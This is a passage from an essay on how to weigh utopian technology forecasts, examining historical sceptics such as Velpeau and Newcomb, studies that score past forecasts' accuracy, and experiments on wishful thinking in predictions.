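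Malthus also argues that our impressions are more reliable than those of past observers. The ancient observer, he says, had no idea why people make steady progress in some fields and always fail in others. We know some of the causes, so we can better judge at least what not to expect. He gives telescopes as an example. The people who first improved them probably thought that bigger telescopes would always be better, but experience had shown that very large ones had a narrow field of view and too little light, and magnified the atmosphere.

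Astronomers now use mirrors several metres across, and they have put telescopes in orbit, above the atmosphere that Malthus thought would spoil the view. The difficulties he listed were real, but they came from the designs of his time. Conservation of energy, by contrast, rules out perpetual motion in any design. Malthus couldn't have known that, because physicists only worked out the principle in the middle of the next century. He relied on the record of failed attempts, and in 1798 heavier-than-air flight had a long record of failure too.

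His demand for some indication would have helped him more. Birds were an indication that something heavier than air could fly, and the friar Roger Bacon had imagined a machine with beating wings in the thirteenth century. But nobody had ever seen an animal or a mill keep working without food, fuel, wind or water.

Malthus's view can accommodate the uranium example, though it seems a harder case because nothing in 1890 pointed to it. He never denied that surprises would come, and he expected great discoveries, particularly in physics. In 1890 the whole history of science supported the expectation that physicists would find something astonishing within fifty years. A forecast that two lumps of metal would destroy a city would also have been right, but the forecaster would have had no reason to pick that marvel over a thousand others. Clarke himself says that no scientist could have predicted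 it. Past surprises are evidence that more will come, but a forecaster needs other evidence that his particular surprise will be among them.

### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory, treats Clarke's law as a warning about forecasts. In MIT Technology Review in 2017, he imagined bringing Isaac Newton to the chapel of his old Cambridge college and handing him an iPhone. Newton watches a film of the English countryside, hears some church music and zooms in on his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. But he can't explain how the phone works. He had explained optics and gravity, but he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, and he lived a century before Michael Faraday's work on electricity.

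Brooks then asks what else Newton would think the phone could do. Prisms work forever, so Newton might expect the phone to run forever without a charge. Since it makes light without fire, he might think it could also turn lead into gold. Urban uses his visitor to weaken our doubts, but Brooks's example should make us less confident in our hopes, because a person who can't explain a device can't tell what its limits are.

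He concludes that once an imagined technology is indistinguishable from magic, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable", meaning that no evidence could show it to be wrong. He was thinking of debates about artificial general intelligence, by which he meant machines that operate in the world much as living beings do. When he expressed doubts, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, which, as he rightly says, isn't an argument.

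But "anything one says" is too strong. Newton could have learned that the phone's battery runs down by leaving it on overnight, and that the phone can't make gold by trying it on some lead. Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet, but a forecast that it will do a particular task by a particular year can turn out false, and we already have good reason to doubt a claim that it will run without energy. Claims can't fail when they name no task or date, such as the claim that the machine will be powerful beyond anything we can imagine.

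Not knowing a technology's limits is also a problem for a confident sceptic. Brooks rightly says that nothing in the universe is without limit, but hearing that the phone had limits would hardly have helped Newton, who needed to know where they were. Someone who can't tell how far a technology will go shouldn't be confident either that it will fulfil a forecast or that it will fall short.

Brooks's own examples show how quickly the limits can move. He described a computer that labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, and listed six questions that such a system had no chance of answering:

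- What shape is a Frisbee?
- Roughly how far can a person throw one?
- Can a person eat one?
- Roughly how many people play at once?
- Can a three-month-old play?
- Is today's weather suitable?

By 2026, widely used AI assistants accept photographs and routinely answer questions like these, although they may have to look up the weather for the last one. Brooks also called the AI systems of 2017 "incredibly narrow" and said that machine learning needed special-purpose code and a custom structure for each new field. That description is also out of date, because a single model can now translate, write programs and describe pictures.

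Brooks was describing the systems of 2017, and he allowed that isolated breakthroughs could bring rapid improvement, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But anyone who took his list to show what computers would still be unable to do in 2026 was wrong, and we can tell because he named the tasks. A prediction in 2017 that a computer would answer all six questions within ten years might have sounded like magic, but anyone could have checked it. Brooks's complaint is therefore a good reason to ask forecasters for a list like his, but less of a reason to disbelieve forecasters who can provide one.

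### Should a good forecast sound ridiculous?

Some futurists think it is almost a good sign when an idea about the future sounds ridiculous. Jim Dator made this one of his half-joking laws in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*: "Any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." He argues that new technologies make new behaviour and values possible, and that these seem obscene, stupid or impossible to people who grew up with the old ones, but eventually seem normal.

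Dator thinks nobody can predict the future and wants people to consider several alternatives, so an idea that everyone already holds adds little. He doesn't mean that useful ideas are true. His law is still too sweeping, because a town council would find it very useful to learn that it will have twice as many residents over eighty in twenty years, and nobody would laugh at that idea.

The law also doesn't imply that ridiculous ideas are usually useful. Even if every useful idea looked ridiculous, most ridiculous ideas could still be useless. Dator accepts this in his corollaries, where he says that some ideas deserve their ridicule and that futurists have to produce evidence to make the others plausible.

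Christine Peterson, as president of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, included the qualification in her version of the maxim. She said that if your picture of the long-term future looks like science fiction, it might be wrong, but "if it doesn't look like science ...". Gizmodo's *Future Scenarios that Don’t Look Like SciFi Are Wrong* takes the remark from the *Washington Post*, but its headline keeps only the second half. On her view, looking like science fiction is necessary for being right but not sufficient. This is logically sound, and it rules out the backwards reading that Dator's law invites.

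"Definitely" is still an exaggeration for single claims. People will probably still wear shoes in 2126, and that prediction doesn't sound futuristic. The maxim is more plausible for a whole picture of life a century from now, which would be suspicious if it contained nothing strange.

Suppose Peterson is exactly right about such pictures. As in the earlier example of forecasts for a century ahead, say that 10% are true and that 90% of the false ones look strange. Out of 1,000 pictures, all 100 true ones look strange, along with 810 of the 900 false ones. A strange-looking picture has about an 11% chance of being true, up from 10%. The maxim rules out the 90 sober-looking pictures but doesn't help anyone choose among the other 910.

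The futurist Joseph Voros has better advice for that in The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures*. He adopts Dator's law with enthusiasm, but he also recommends finding the unspoken assumption that makes an idea seem impossible and checking whether it still holds. Campbell's Moon rocket seemed impossible because of an assumed very low acceleration, which an engineer could drop, whereas a perpetual-motion machine seems impossible because of the conservation of energy, which still holds.

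## How past forecasts and dismissals turned out

Urban's visitor from 1750 is imaginary, but real people wrote down what they thought of painless surgery, flying machines and new sources of power before anyone knew how these would turn out. Some gave reasons, so we can check whether a mistaken sceptic had missed some evidence, miscalculated or simply found the idea fantastic.

### Velpeau and the chimera

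Alfred Velpeau, a leading Paris surgeon, wrote in an 1839 manual of operative surgery that avoiding pain in operations was "a chimera which it is not permitted to pursue at this day" (quoted in Bause, 2015, *Carte-de-Visite of Velpeau by Reutlinger*). He argued that patients never thought of the knife without the pain, so surgeons had to accept that the two went together. Seven years later, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while the surgeon John Collins Warren cut into the patient's jaw. Velpeau eventually changed his mind after hearing the news.

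Defenders of bold forecasts still quote Velpeau. BLTC Research, a group that hopes technology will one day abolish mental as well as physical pain, quotes him in *Alfred-Armand-Louis-Marie Velpeau*. Its version ends at "chimera" and omits "at this day". Velpeau was telling surgeons what not to attempt in 1839, and he didn't say that surgery would always hurt. His advice was still bad, because the means to prevent the pain already existed.

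The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. In 1828 an English doctor, Henry Hill Hickman, who had operated on animals made unconscious with carbon dioxide, took the idea to Paris and appealed to the King of France, but nothing came of it. The historian Alison Winter, in *Mesmerism and the Introduction of Surgical Anesthesia to Victorian England*, describes how people of almost every class watched the effects of ether and nitrous oxide in music halls, and could buy both. She writes that nobody seems to have thought of using them against surgical pain before the 1840s. That overlooks Davy and Hickman, but she is right that hardly anyone acted on the idea. Velpeau's case therefore differed from Comte's, because a surgeon in 1839 needed only ether and a willing patient to try the idea.

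Doctors also heard reports of painless operations before Morton's, and many refused to believe them. The reports came from mesmerists, who claimed to put people into a trance by moving their hands over them. In 1842 a surgeon amputated the leg of James Wombell, a labourer from Nottinghamshire, while he was in such a trance. Wombell moaned quietly but didn't stir, even when the surgeon cut the sciatic nerve, and said afterwards that he had felt no pain. Some doctors accused him of feeling everything and keeping the leg still on purpose. Critics in these disputes, according to Winter, took a moan as proof that the patient was awake and stillness as a sign of conscious control, so no operation could have satisfied someone who used both arguments.

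One medical editor was horrified that one person might take away another's sensations, and thought this would "tear down" all the fences in society. Like Thoreau's chief complaint about Etzler's book, his objection concerned whether the practice would be good, not whether it was possible.

Ether had a much warmer reception, although Morton's patient moaned and moved, and later said the operation had felt as if someone were scraping his skin with a hoe. Warren told the audience, "Gentlemen, this is no humbug." Winter argues that doctors welcomed ether largely because it rid them of the mesmerists, who threatened their authority. Rivalry may well explain part of the welcome, but doctors also had a fair reason to distrust mesmerists, who offered clairvoyance and prophecy too. Other surgeons could also try ether for themselves much more easily.

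### Newcomb's flying machine

Simon Newcomb, whom Clarke mocked for his supposed proof against aeroplanes, gave much fuller reasons than Velpeau. In McClure's Magazine in September 1901, he argued that a machine able to carry even one man through the air at will would require some new metal or some new force. In The Independent on 22 October 1903, he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Small machines might therefore fly, but larger ones would be at a growing disadvantage.

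Newcomb's doubts about aeroplanes fitted the evidence quite well. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unmanned steam-driven models for more than half a mile in 1896, but his full-sized machine had fallen into the Potomac about two weeks before Newcomb's second article. Newcomb also asked how a pilot would stop, since only speed keeps an aeroplane up. He thought airships had better prospects because their lift grows with their volume.

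The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later, with ordinary materials and a petrol engine that their mechanic had built. Newcomb's rule about size is correct for machines of the same shape at the same speed, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice the size needs to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. That takes a more powerful engine, and one can't tell from Newcomb's rule whether engines were already powerful enough for their weight. His worry about stopping was weaker. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896, the Wrights had made hundreds more in 1902, and nearly all of these ended in a safe landing.

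Newcomb had an argument against flight and didn't dismiss it merely because it sounded fantastic. Part of his argument was correct, and anyone who knew about the gliders could have found a flaw in the rest.

### The Keely motor

John Keely of Philadelphia announced in the early 1870s that he had found a new force, which he could release from water with vibrations. Investors formed a company to develop his motor, and he gave demonstrations for more than twenty years but never produced an engine for sale. In 1888 a court briefly jailed him for refusing to reveal how the motor worked. Sceptics, including Scientific American, suspected that it ran on compressed air. After Keely died in 1898, investigators searched his laboratory and found a three-ton steel sphere and some tubing in the basement. They concluded that he had used the sphere as a hidden reservoir of compressed air.

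The sceptics were right about Keely, but conservation of energy alone couldn't have settled the matter. Keely said his power came from an unknown source, and within five years of his death physicists were measuring heat from radium that really did come from one. The better reason to doubt him was that he controlled the demonstrations himself, when he could have let a stranger run the motor for a week in an empty field. His secrecy alone was weaker evidence. Morton also tried at first to hide what his vapour was, by disguising its smell and calling it Letheon, but other surgeons could use it and watch their patients sleep.

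### Lists of mistaken experts

Anthologies of bad predictions include doubters who were wrong, like Velpeau and Newcomb, but seldom doubters who were right, like those who doubted Keely. Some of the best-known entries also appear to be made up. Charles Duell, who ran the United States Patent Office, supposedly declared in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. Nobody has found the remark in his writings, his report for that year recorded an increase in patents, and a similar line appeared as a joke in the magazine Punch. There is also no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM forecast a world market for about five computers. Velpeau's words are genuine, but quoting them without his qualification makes him sound more foolish than he was.

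Even a list of genuine quotations couldn't show how often sceptics are wrong. Suppose the list has 20 entries. If experts made 40 dismissals of that kind, half were mistaken and the next one deserves little trust, but if they made 2,000, only 1% were mistaken. The list would be the same in both cases because it doesn't include a count of all the dismissals from which the compiler picked. People rarely reprint correct dismissals. They still write about Keely because he took investors' money for so long, but most of the machines that came to nothing have been forgotten, along with the engineers who expected them to fail.

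Lists of failed forecasts have the same defect, because someone who studies only failures can't tell whether successful forecasts were made in the same way. A 2009 essay in the science fiction magazine Locus attributes the genre's successes to the law of averages, since a few of many thousands of predictions are bound to come true. It then draws seven fallacies from predictions that failed and uses them to reject current ones. One fallacy is assuming that people will use a new technology the way they used an older one. The essay's example is the editor Hugo Gernsback, who in the 1920s imagined acres of solar panels turning to face the sun and supplying electricity to homes. The essay concludes that huge solar plants don't make much sense except perhaps in orbit. Energy companies have since built many of them on the ground, often with panels that follow the sun.

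### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Finding out how often forecasts succeed requires scoring every forecast in a set chosen without regard to how they turned out. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the whole list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in all other fields.

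Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that eight experts separately rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 was for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 for a good one that had come true, a 3 for one that might still come true, and a 4 or 5 for one that was plainly wrong or made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

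Under this rule, a forecast could fail even if seven of eight judges thought it had come true. If those seven found it unremarkable and gave it a 2, while the eighth thought it hadn't happened yet and gave it a 3, the average was 2.125, which was too high to pass. An eighth judge who was impressed and gave it a 1 would have lowered the average instead. The scale therefore combines whether a forecast came true with how remarkable it was, and a test of whether sounding utopian counts against a forecast would have to measure the two separately.

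The best-rated forecasts included cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Hibernation may seem the more utopian forecast now partly because we know that business computers arrived and it didn't. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked experts in 1967 how likely they found each item, so we can't know how surprising the successes would have seemed.

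The failures may have come from extending past trends rather than from wild imagination. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, as Kahn's Hudson Institute did, would have expected far more than happened. He says such a projection would have been too cautious only in electronics. Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to steady growth in capability and falling costs, which were already visible in 1967. If both are right, forecasters did well where a trend continued and badly where it slowed, however strange their forecasts sounded.

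Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Fewer than half of the 100 innovations on their first list came true, though they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, on which they expected a smaller share to come true. He rejects it because they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds that could be as good as five to one, or about 83%. They must have thought the first 100 were likelier than that.

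### Forecasts with dates, and forecasts of weapons

A forecast that gives a date can fail on timing even if the predicted event eventually happens. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts' forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen.

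Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that study's scoring rule and success rates. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was right if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did, even though the rule allowed longer-range forecasts a larger error in years.

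Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This contradicts the impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists often promise things too soon. But nobody can measure the timing error for an event that hasn't happened. If the comparison left out forecasts whose dates had passed without the event happening, it understated how often forecasters predicted events too early.

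Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure from their own collection of forecasts, which scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. They searched publications of the 1990s for forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 and took 81 from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists with doctorates scored the forecasts in their own fields, so each forecast had between four and ten assessors. A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any developed country, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Assessors could also give part marks.

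As in Albright's review, forecasts about information did better. Those about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. This pattern appears in three collections, but two of them cover decades in which computer chips kept getting cheaper and better, and forecasters can't count on that in every period.

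The 0.76 warrants caution. Many of the forecasts were for modest advances, such as a laser-guided tank shell or a precision-guided mortar round. Some said that a technology would *not* arrive, so the list includes both a forecast that aircraft-mounted lasers would shoot down other aircraft and one that laser weapons wouldn't be available on the ground or in the air. Military planners may also know what is already in development, and armies pay for some of the things their planners predict.

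On the other hand, Kott and Perconti were hard on the forecasters in one respect. When an author wrote that something was possible if research went well, they removed the condition and scored it as a plain forecast. They also give an even higher figure of 89%, which counts a forecast as a success if researchers in that area had made significant advances and were still working. By that standard, a forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would be a success.

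The study doesn't count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. It describes this as perhaps its most serious limitation, and one that is common in the field. A forecaster can get nearly everything on his list right and still miss the most important invention, and his success rate would not reflect the omission.

### Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky commissioned the firm Arb Research to collect past predictions, including Clarke's own, and described the collection in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He wanted people who weren't famous for having been right, so he chose the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. The researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, for predictions. They judged whether each prediction had come true, whether it concerned the technology alone or its interaction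 with the economy or culture, and how difficult it had been to make. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions with horizons of 30 years or more.

Clarke got 129 predictions right and 148 wrong, a success rate of about 47%, excluding 48 that were too ambiguous to count. Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32%).

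In 1964 Clarke correctly predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. In 1950 he was also right that the first close looks at the planets would probably come from unmanned craft that didn't attempt to land. But in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 he imagined factories that would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. Clarke said that calling a project fantastic was no argument against it, but Karnofsky was less impressed by his successes than by Asimov's, because many of Clarke's amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting.

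These figures depend on how the scorers interpreted vaguely worded forecasts. Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, "C.O.D.", and was yours when you paid for it. The scorers took this as a forecast of commercial trips and marked it wrong. A more generous reader could take it to mean that the technology would be ready for any government willing to spend enough.

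The sharpest division in the data is between capability forecasts and the rest. Across the three writers, 110 of 216 predictions about what technology could do came true (51%). Of the predictions that also involved the economy or culture, which are mostly social forecasts, 61 of 173 came true (35%). *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found the same pattern in an older collection of predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. These results support Thoreau's guess that the people would be a greater obstacle than the machinery.

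### Forecasters who gave probabilities

None of the collections so far records how probable each forecaster thought each outcome was. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for exactly that, in a tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute published the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

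Both groups had underrated progress in artificial intelligence. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty on that question was 3.8 points for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.7. Across the olympiad and three standard tests of AI systems, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

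But the same superforecasters and experts were too hopeful about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the typical superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the typical expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, and the experts' was 600,000.

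Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly and about unlikely events that didn't happen. A person who always expects nothing dramatic can therefore do well on average and still be badly wrong about the olympiad. The forecasters didn't record whether a gold medal struck them as absurd, so their low numbers may just as easily have come from a careful look at the AI systems of 2022 as from a first impression.

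### Why the success rates disagree

| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100, for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Dated technology forecasts, up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% |
| Dated technology forecasts, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| 81 military forecasts from the 1990s, for 2020 | Working system by 2020, with part marks | 76% (average mark) |
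| 389 predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Scorers judged that it had come true | 44% |

Long-range forecasts have been scored as 76% accurate and as 14% accurate, and a large part of the gap comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a general predicted in 1995 that a robot scout would be ready in 2020, and engineers completed one in 2009. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, he was right because the robot existed by 2020. Under the rule for dated forecasts, he was wrong because the robot came eleven years early, and the allowed error is 30% of the 25-year span, or seven and a half years. If the robot was ready only in 2024, he would be wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

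Standards of evidence can matter even more than the rule. Supporters of Kurzweil counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total. Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7%. Two other assessments, which Karnofsky summarises, fall between these. They found about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 true as false, but nearly three times as many false as true among those for 2019. A single percentage for all futurists means little if careful readers can differ by a factor of twelve over one man's record.

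A forecaster's success rate also depends on which predictions they choose to make. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made rash ones. Forecasters can also raise their success rate by predicting that unlikely things won't happen. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, drawn up in 1981. The forecasters expected nine to occur and nine not to. By 2011 they had been right about 13 of the 18, or 72%, but it is often easier to forecast that something won't happen.

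This makes it hard to choose a base rate for a new utopian forecast. The military forecasts are a poor reference class for a promise to end all disease, since hardly anyone would have called a guided mortar round utopian. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of hibernation and cheap missile defence are closer, but so is their forecast of worldwide communications, which came true.

### The missing rating

A direct test of the objection to utopian forecasts would need a rating of how utopian each forecast looked at the time. Researchers could show readers new forecasts without the arguments for them, and ask them to rate separately how strange, how desirable and how complete each one seems. After the forecast dates had passed, they could calculate the likelihood ratio. None of the collections here contains such ratings, and no published study seems to either.

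Arb's difficulty ratings come closest. Arb gave a 1 to predictions of things already generally known, a 3 to speculative predictions that followed a trend, a 4 to those that went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed, and a 5 to those with no trend to go on. For the three writers together, 25 of the 62 predictions rated 4 or 5 came true (40%), compared with 146 of the other 327 (45%). So about 15% of the true predictions and 17% of the false ones were rated 4 or 5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.86. This is close to the invented figure of 0.89 in the earlier example of forecasts for a century ahead.

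This result depends almost entirely on Heinlein, who got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong. Without him, 53% of the difficult predictions came true and 45% of the others, which gives a ratio of about 1.3, so difficulty would count in a forecast's favour. With so few cases, chance could easily explain either result.

A more basic problem is that the ratings may depend partly on whether the predictions came true. The scorers made them decades later, when they could know what had happened, and the description of the highest grade includes the word "prescient", which would be odd for a false prediction. The ratings also measure how far a prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time, not how desirable the predicted outcome was.

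Wise's comparison doesn't require judging in hindsight how surprising an outcome was. He found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. If a departure from the present were a strong sign of error, the predictions of change should have been less accurate. But small changes, such as a slightly faster train, also count as change, so we can learn little from this result about forecasts as radical as floating islands.

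Kahn and Wiener's 1967 lists are a better starting point. They listed 100 very likely innovations, 25 less likely ones, and ten "radical possibilities" that they didn't expect by 2000, or perhaps ever. These labels reflect considered opinions rather than first impressions, but hindsight can't have influenced them. Albright's panel scored only the first list. Scoring the other two by the same rule would show whether the forecasts that two professional futurists found hardest to believe failed more often than the rest. With only ten radical possibilities, though, one or two surprises would change the result considerably.

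## Wishful thinking, promotion and the comparison with religion

Critics of a utopian forecast often shift their attention from the forecast to the forecaster. They say that people believe what they would like to be true, that investors and governments pay for promises, and that newspapers and readers pass on the exciting ones. An attractive forecast can then spread widely with little evidence. Asimov made a similar point when he said that people believe what comforts them.

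If the critics are right, the attractive forecasts that reach the public come true less often than the dull ones. Forecasters may fool themselves, or they may know better and exaggerate to raise money. They may also be honest and careful, but the public hears only the most exciting forecast out of a hundred. Psychologists have mostly studied self-deception, often using cards and sport because the results come in quickly.

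### Marked cards and football fans

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite these figures but don't accept them as proof of desirability bias. Voters may know things about a candidate that lead them both to like him and to expect him to win, and some people back whoever they think is winning. An experimenter has to control which outcome each person wants in order to show that the wish causes the prediction.

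In 1953 the psychologist Francis Irwin tested whether people are more likely to expect an outcome when they want it. He told students what share of the cards in a pack were marked and asked whether they expected to draw a marked one. They said yes 61% of the time when a marked card would gain them points and 48% of the time when it would lose them points. An earlier experiment with children had found a much larger effect. When a tenth of the cards were winning ones, almost half the children expected to draw one, but none did when the same cards meant losing a point.

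Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over it. Desirability clearly affected yes-or-no predictions about chance events. Across 12 samples with 841 people, the odds that someone predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable as when it was undesirable. So if half of a group predict a marked card when it would lose them money, about 69% predict it when it would win them money.

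When people instead gave a probability, or said how confident they were, the effect disappeared. The average effect over nine samples was 0.01 standard deviations, and half of the results went the other way. Hungry students, however, did become more confident of drawing the winning card when the prize was a hamburger. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* explains the difference as biased guessing. A person may know that half the cards are marked, but if he has to guess, he guesses the card he wants. Etzler's promise of paradise within ten years was a flat prediction of this kind. He might have been more careful if asked for odds, though nothing in his book suggests it.

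Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on events other than games of chance, and four of them showed a clear effect. In one, the experimenter sorted people into teams, and they then rated their own team's chances at darts 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In another, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy quiz categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have forgotten that the opponent would face the same questions. The average effect was a small 0.2 standard deviations, and Krizan and Windschitl call the evidence for desirability bias "surprisingly thin".

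Some of this thin evidence may reflect attention rather than desire. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), researchers promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next game. These people rated the team's chances higher than people whose money depended on its opponent. But when the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, people overrated that team too. New technologies get plenty of attention, so people might overrate them even without wanting them.

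However, people don't wish very strongly for a small cash prize. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied fans of American football, who have stronger feelings about the outcome. Each week of the 17-week 2008 season, the fans predicted the coming games and received small payments for accuracy. The researchers analysed the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys. These fans predicted that their favourite teams would win 69% of their games, but the teams won 50%. The fans were as biased after four months of results as after four weeks, although they got better at telling which games their team was more likely to win.

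The bias was largest in close games. Fans treated a 50% chance of winning as if it were about 70%, and a 30% chance as if it were 50%. They also favoured teams that they merely liked, and were more optimistic in weeks when they wanted a win more. These patterns held after the researchers accounted for how good the teams were and how well the fans knew the teams.

Most of the fans probably believed their predictions and weren't just picking their team out of loyalty. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) promised some fans $5 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game and others $50. Even for $50, fans of a team were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win, though some may still have valued loyalty above the money.

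Someone who forecasts a new technology has fewer checks on his hopes than a football fan has. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishes when they know someone will compare their prediction with the result. A fan learns the result within the week, but a sixty-year-old who makes a forecast for 2070 probably never will. His forecast is also much more ambiguous than a close game.

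Wanting an outcome can also make it more likely, when people are able to influence it. The experiments deliberately left out such outcomes, and fans can't help their team much by wanting it to win. But a runner who wants to win a race trains harder, which raises her chances. Smallpox was eradicated partly because Henderson and his staff wanted to get rid of it.

### What a hopeful forecast is still worth

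Suppose a fan follows his team through 100 games, of which it wins 50. Like the fans in the study, he predicts a win 69 times. Say that 41 of these predictions are right and 28 are wrong, a split invented for the example. When he predicts a win, his team wins 59% of the time, so a neutral listener who started at 50% should become a little more confident of a win. In the 31 games where he predicts a defeat, his team loses 71% of the time. The listener learns more from his predictions of defeat because he makes them against his own wishes.

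The likelihood ratio for his hopeful predictions is 0.82 divided by 0.56, or about 1.5. A more biased fan would have a ratio closer to 1, and a fan who always predicts a win has a ratio of exactly 1, so his predictions are uninformative. But the ratio falls below 1 only if a fan predicts wins more often before defeats than before victories, and wishful thinking alone gives him no reason to do that.

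The same applies to technology. A listener might give an invention a 10% chance of working, then raise her estimate to 20% when an engineer promises that it will work. If she then learns that he has longed for it since childhood, she should move back towards 10%, but not down to 5%. His longing makes his promise weaker evidence for the invention, but it isn't evidence against it.

### Forecasters and their own deaths

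Wishes should influence a forecast most when the forecaster's own life is at stake. In 1798 Malthus suspected that a longing for immortality lay behind the forecasts of longer life he was attacking. Two centuries later the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the forecasters' ages. Each forecaster expected the technology around the time they would turn seventy. This story comes third-hand, through Rodney Brooks and the writer Kevin Kelly, and according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data. Kelly turned it into a law that people expect exciting technologies at the last moment they could still benefit from them.

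Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI*, using predictions of when machines would match human thinking. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that window.

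If people predict that the machine will arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters should expect it much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and their predicted wait in the version of the dataset it used.

These tests count against the strict form of the law, but wishful thinking could take other forms. Anyone who hopes to benefit from a machine would rather have it at 45 than at 79, so there is no particular reason for hopeful predictions to cluster just before death. A machine that thinks like a person also wouldn't automatically save anyone's life, so AI Impacts thinks the law might still hold for copying minds. As a better test of wishful thinking in general, it proposes asking whether people who think human-level AI would be good for society also expect it sooner.

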